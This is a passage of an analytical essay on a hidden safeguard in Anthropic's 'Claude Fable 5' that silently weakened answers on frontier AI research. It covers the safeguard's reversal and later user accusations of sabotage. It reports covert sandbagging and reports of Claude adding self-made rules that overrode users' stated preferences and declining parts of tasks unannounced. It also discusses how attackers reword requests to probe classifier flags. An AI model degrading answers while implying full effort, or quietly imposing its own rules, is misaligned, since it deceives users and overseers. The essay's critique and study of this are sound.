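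The safeguard was hard to disguise. In the system card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in Mythos 5, the same underlying model without Fable's extra safeguards. Anthropic tracked these signs in the model's output and internal activity, and found no increase in the version it launched. If it had released one of the prototypes, users might have recognised the safeguard by its side effects, much as attackers recognised rejected RSA ciphertexts by a reset connection.

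### Anthropic's case for hiding it

Anthropic did not explain why it had hidden the safeguard until it reversed the decision. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement from the company's developer account: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time. Anthropic said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, which let it ship Fable 5 quickly "with very few false positives".

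The reasoning is that a developer who sees each flag can reword a forbidden request until the flag disappears. To stop them, the classifier also has to catch the rewordings, many of which resemble harmless requests, so it flags more honest users. If flags are hidden, the developer doesn't know which requests to reword, so the classifier doesn't need to catch as many rewordings and can flag fewer honest users.

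This argument is sound but incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute's attack on deployed classifiers needed only their flags, which shows that this feedback is valuable to attackers. But Anthropic published no false positive rate for the hidden safeguard, so outsiders can't check how much narrower it was.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises a difficulty for the argument that silence makes a safeguard harder to defeat. Anthropic didn't use silence against cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater, even though Fable 5 could have pretended to search for software flaws and reported that it found none. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had already run visible classifiers on earlier models and could extend them, but had less experience of filtering AI research. If so, the secrecy was partly a substitute for a classifier that wasn't ready.

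### What researchers objected to

The reaction began within hours of the release. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) shared a post by Jonathon Ready highlighting the passage in the system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported criticism from supporters of open models, AI safety researchers and former Anthropic employees.

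Some critics objected to the restriction itself, and their objections apply equally to an open refusal. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy strengthened the claim that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

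The secrecy caused further problems, starting with uncertainty about which requests the safeguard covered. Much AI safety research involves training and inspecting language models, which can look just like frontier development from the outside. *Thoughts* describes asking many friends in the field whether the safeguard would affect their work. Almost none could tell, and this made them very hesitant to use Fable 5, even though the safeguard might never have affected their requests.

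Anyone in that position also had to wonder whether the safeguard had caused each bad answer. Suppose it weakened the answers to 1% of a researcher's requests, and that weakened answers were poor half the time and ordinary answers a tenth of the time. About one poor answer in 21 would then be due to the safeguard, and the researcher could not tell which one. With 0.03% of traffic affected overall, the share would be far smaller for most customers, but they could not check it either.

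Users couldn't report false positives either. *Thoughts* says that complaints made earlier classifiers more precise, and that without them Anthropic would lose both this information and some of its motive to improve. Anthropic kept Fable traffic for 30 days, so it could still have examined flagged requests itself. But a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a request about training code came from a competitor or a university, which the user could have explained.

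Because of the same lack of information, users who saw Fable 5 get worse at some kind of task could not have known whether Anthropic had widened the hidden category or the model itself had become less capable. An outside auditor could have checked the category's scope without revealing individual verdicts. *Thoughts* includes a reply generated by Fable 5 that recommends such audits, but warns that articles about the policy probably influenced the reply. The original section 1.5 did not provide for any audits.

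Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, accepted Anthropic's right to openly filter cybersecurity and biology, even though those filters seemed too sensitive. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asked why the company had not built another visible classifier for AI research. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge "categorically misaligned AI".

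Lambert's word comes from research on scheming, in which a model appears cooperative while secretly pursuing other aims. Researchers test for models that deliberately underperform. A user of Fable 5 with the safeguard active would have seen similar behavior, but Anthropic had caused it. Anthropic's system card also assesses the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. After the change, Anthropic removed a footnote from that section about the alignment of models with the hidden safeguard.

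Anthropic disclosed the policy, though not prominently, and hid only the occasions on which it applied. Similarly, ML-KEM's rejection procedure is public, while the seed is kept secret. Honest users of ML-KEM can ignore the procedure because they practically never trigger it, but honest users of Fable 5 could not be sure that they would not trigger the safeguard. The disclosure therefore made them suspicious of answers that were probably genuine.

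### Whether a capable laboratory would notice

The safeguard was meant for expert developers, and readers of *Thoughts* disagreed about whether it would fool them. One commenter expected Chinese developers to study the pattern for a few hours, learn to recognise weakened answers and treat them exactly like refusals. This commenter thought the secrecy would mislead only ordinary people without the time or skill to investigate. Another doubted that developers could recognise weakened answers so easily if they had never seen Fable 5's full ability in AI research and had nothing to compare its answers with.

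The second commenter has a point about a newly released model. A laboratory that receives a mediocre design for a training system can't easily tell whether the model was held back or had reached its limit. Some work has measurable results, though, such as how fast a program runs on a chip, and over time a laboratory could compare these with what its own engineers or other models achieve. If Fable 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on such tasks while beating it elsewhere, that would be strong evidence of interference.

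Even then, the laboratory would know only that Fable 5 was weak in an area, and would have to run many tests to find where the weakness began, which is much slower than reading a flag. The safeguard might also succeed without deception, because a competitor that recognises a weakened answer still hasn't obtained the better one. As far as the public record shows, nobody outside Anthropic published a test of the hidden version before the company replaced it, so the dispute still rests on plausible arguments.

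### The reversal

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic told Wired and Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". The company also said on its developer account that users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why.

Anthropic kept the restriction but made the response to flagged requests visible. According to the revised system card, dated 11 June, these requests get the same fallback or refusal as flagged requests about cybersecurity or biology. In Anthropic's interviews, Mythos 5 preferred this version but still expressed some concerns.

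The change was not enough for some critics. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have liked Anthropic to drop the whole category. In a note added to his article on 11 June, Lambert praised the quick response but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

### Did false positives rise?

Anthropic's own argument implied that it now needed a broader classifier, and the company warned that users might see more false positives. In the revised system card, it acknowledges that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable 5 sooner, and promises more precise detection later.

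There is little evidence on how large the increase was, or whether there was one. One reader of *Thoughts* reported that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 while they were using it to analyse and try to fix possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The task sounds like ordinary research, and the reader said the answer was so good that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notification. This is only one case, but it suggests that even a well-informed user may miss a silent change of model.

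A proper comparison would need false positive rates from before and after the change, and Anthropic has published neither. The hidden version ran too briefly to draw many complaints, and users couldn't have complained about it anyway because it was designed to be hidden from them. Days later, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 altogether because of the US export controls, and the model did not return until July. The improvements the company announced in August and September concerned biology and cybersecurity.

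The best later evidence comes from Anthropic's documentation for developers, which now lists the restriction as the category "frontier_llm". Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it, but as of September 2026 also lists it among the categories with "low volumes of false positives". A low volume doesn't imply a low rate, because if few people send requests near the boundary, a classifier can make few mistakes in total and still be wrong about a large share of the requests it flags. The documentation also doesn't rule out a temporary rise in false positives in June or July.

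### Suspicions in November

Five months after the reversal, users again accused Claude of working against them. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, traces the dispute to a 24 November post by Pietro Schirano, who has worked for Anthropic as a contractor. Schirano wrote that Claude models would try to sabotage machine-learning research at every stage, and that he had built a tool to send such work to other companies' models.

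Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when it serves the model, but that it had limited some research skills when training Claude Fable 5.2, its newest model. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the launch announcement, which had said the same. In areas such as improving the architecture of language models, Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic said it had made sure the limits did not affect related skills, including general programming and research into how models work internally. For a few topics, the model also falls back to Claude Opus 5 and displays a notice.

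These three ways of restricting the same kind of work give an attacker very different things to observe:

| | Fable 5's hidden safeguard | Its visible replacement | The training limits in Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic changes | The quality of Fable 5's answer to a flagged request | The model that answers a flagged request | The model's skills, for every user |
| What the user learns about a request | Nothing directly | That a classifier flagged it, and why | Nothing, because there is no separate decision about the request |
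| What an attacker can probe | Differences in quality | The flag | The limits of the model's ability |

When the model lacks a skill for all users, there is no verdict on individual requests and so no decision oracle to hide. Anthropic can also describe this limit publicly without making users wonder whether it has singled them out. However, it can't make exceptions for trusted researchers as easily as it can with a classifier, because everyone uses the same trained model.

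Other complaints went beyond AI research. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating service, said that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' stated preferences about skin tone and had sabotaged a system for estimating users' IQ. He said the model seemed to accept a policy on race, then removed it without reporting it.

On 27 November Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. He wrote that users can ask Claude to review and remove those rules, and that Anthropic is trying to reduce the problem in future models. He also noted that people were sharing screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 system card as if it described current models.

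The public evidence doesn't establish deliberate sabotage. Breunig found screenshots and second-hand accounts, but no complete records or experiments that others could repeat. He reports that Fable 5.2 scores below a rival model, GLM-5.3, on a benchmark of AI development, which one would expect from the limits Anthropic announced. Some users relied on Claude's admission of a mistake as evidence, but Breunig points out that models usually apologise when an angry user confronts them, even if they did nothing wrong.

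Breunig had run into silent changes himself. During a series of experiments, Claude took passing remarks as instructions and altered several variables at once, so he had to track down the changes and rerun the experiments. He saw similar behaviour in GPT and GLM models, and in models with their guardrails removed, so a hidden safeguard is unlikely to be the cause. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely solved the problem.

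Still, if Kozloski's account is accurate, "overcaution" describes a model that declined part of a task without saying so. Anthropic may not have intended this, but the user had the same trouble discovering it as with the earlier safeguard. Breunig thinks that safeguard is a large part of why AI researchers no longer give the company the benefit of the doubt.

### Published rules on refusing openly

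Anthropic's rules for Claude already discouraged this kind of concealment. The company trains its models to follow a document it calls Claude's constitution. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude may decline all or part of a task and keep its reasons private, but it should be open that it is declining. If Claude deliberately weakens an answer and passes it off as its best effort, Anthropic describes that as a form of dishonesty.

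The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, had a similar rule. They required models to be open about not complying and never to "sandbag", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying it is their best. They also advised models to leave out any reason for not complying that might be wrong.

Both documents are mainly about how a model should behave. Anthropic's engineers weakened Fable 5's answers from outside the model, so the model need not have chosen to mislead anyone. That distinction may matter to people who study a model's character, but it makes no difference to a customer who relies on the answer.

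OpenAI has also switched models without notifying users each time. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to models better suited to them. Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o found that another model was answering some of their emotional messages without any notice in the conversation. Nick Turley, then the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system and said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. As with Fable 5, the company had disclosed the policy but not each use of it. But in this case OpenAI intended the second model to handle the messages better, and suspicious users could ask which model was active. In Codex, by contrast, OpenAI told users when it switched models for cybersecurity reasons.

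A uniform refusal would satisfy the rules in both documents because it withholds the reason but admits the refusal. Decoy answers and silent degradation would break those rules, so a company that wanted to use them would have to write an exception into its own. Every user who read the exception would have grounds to doubt the answers they received.
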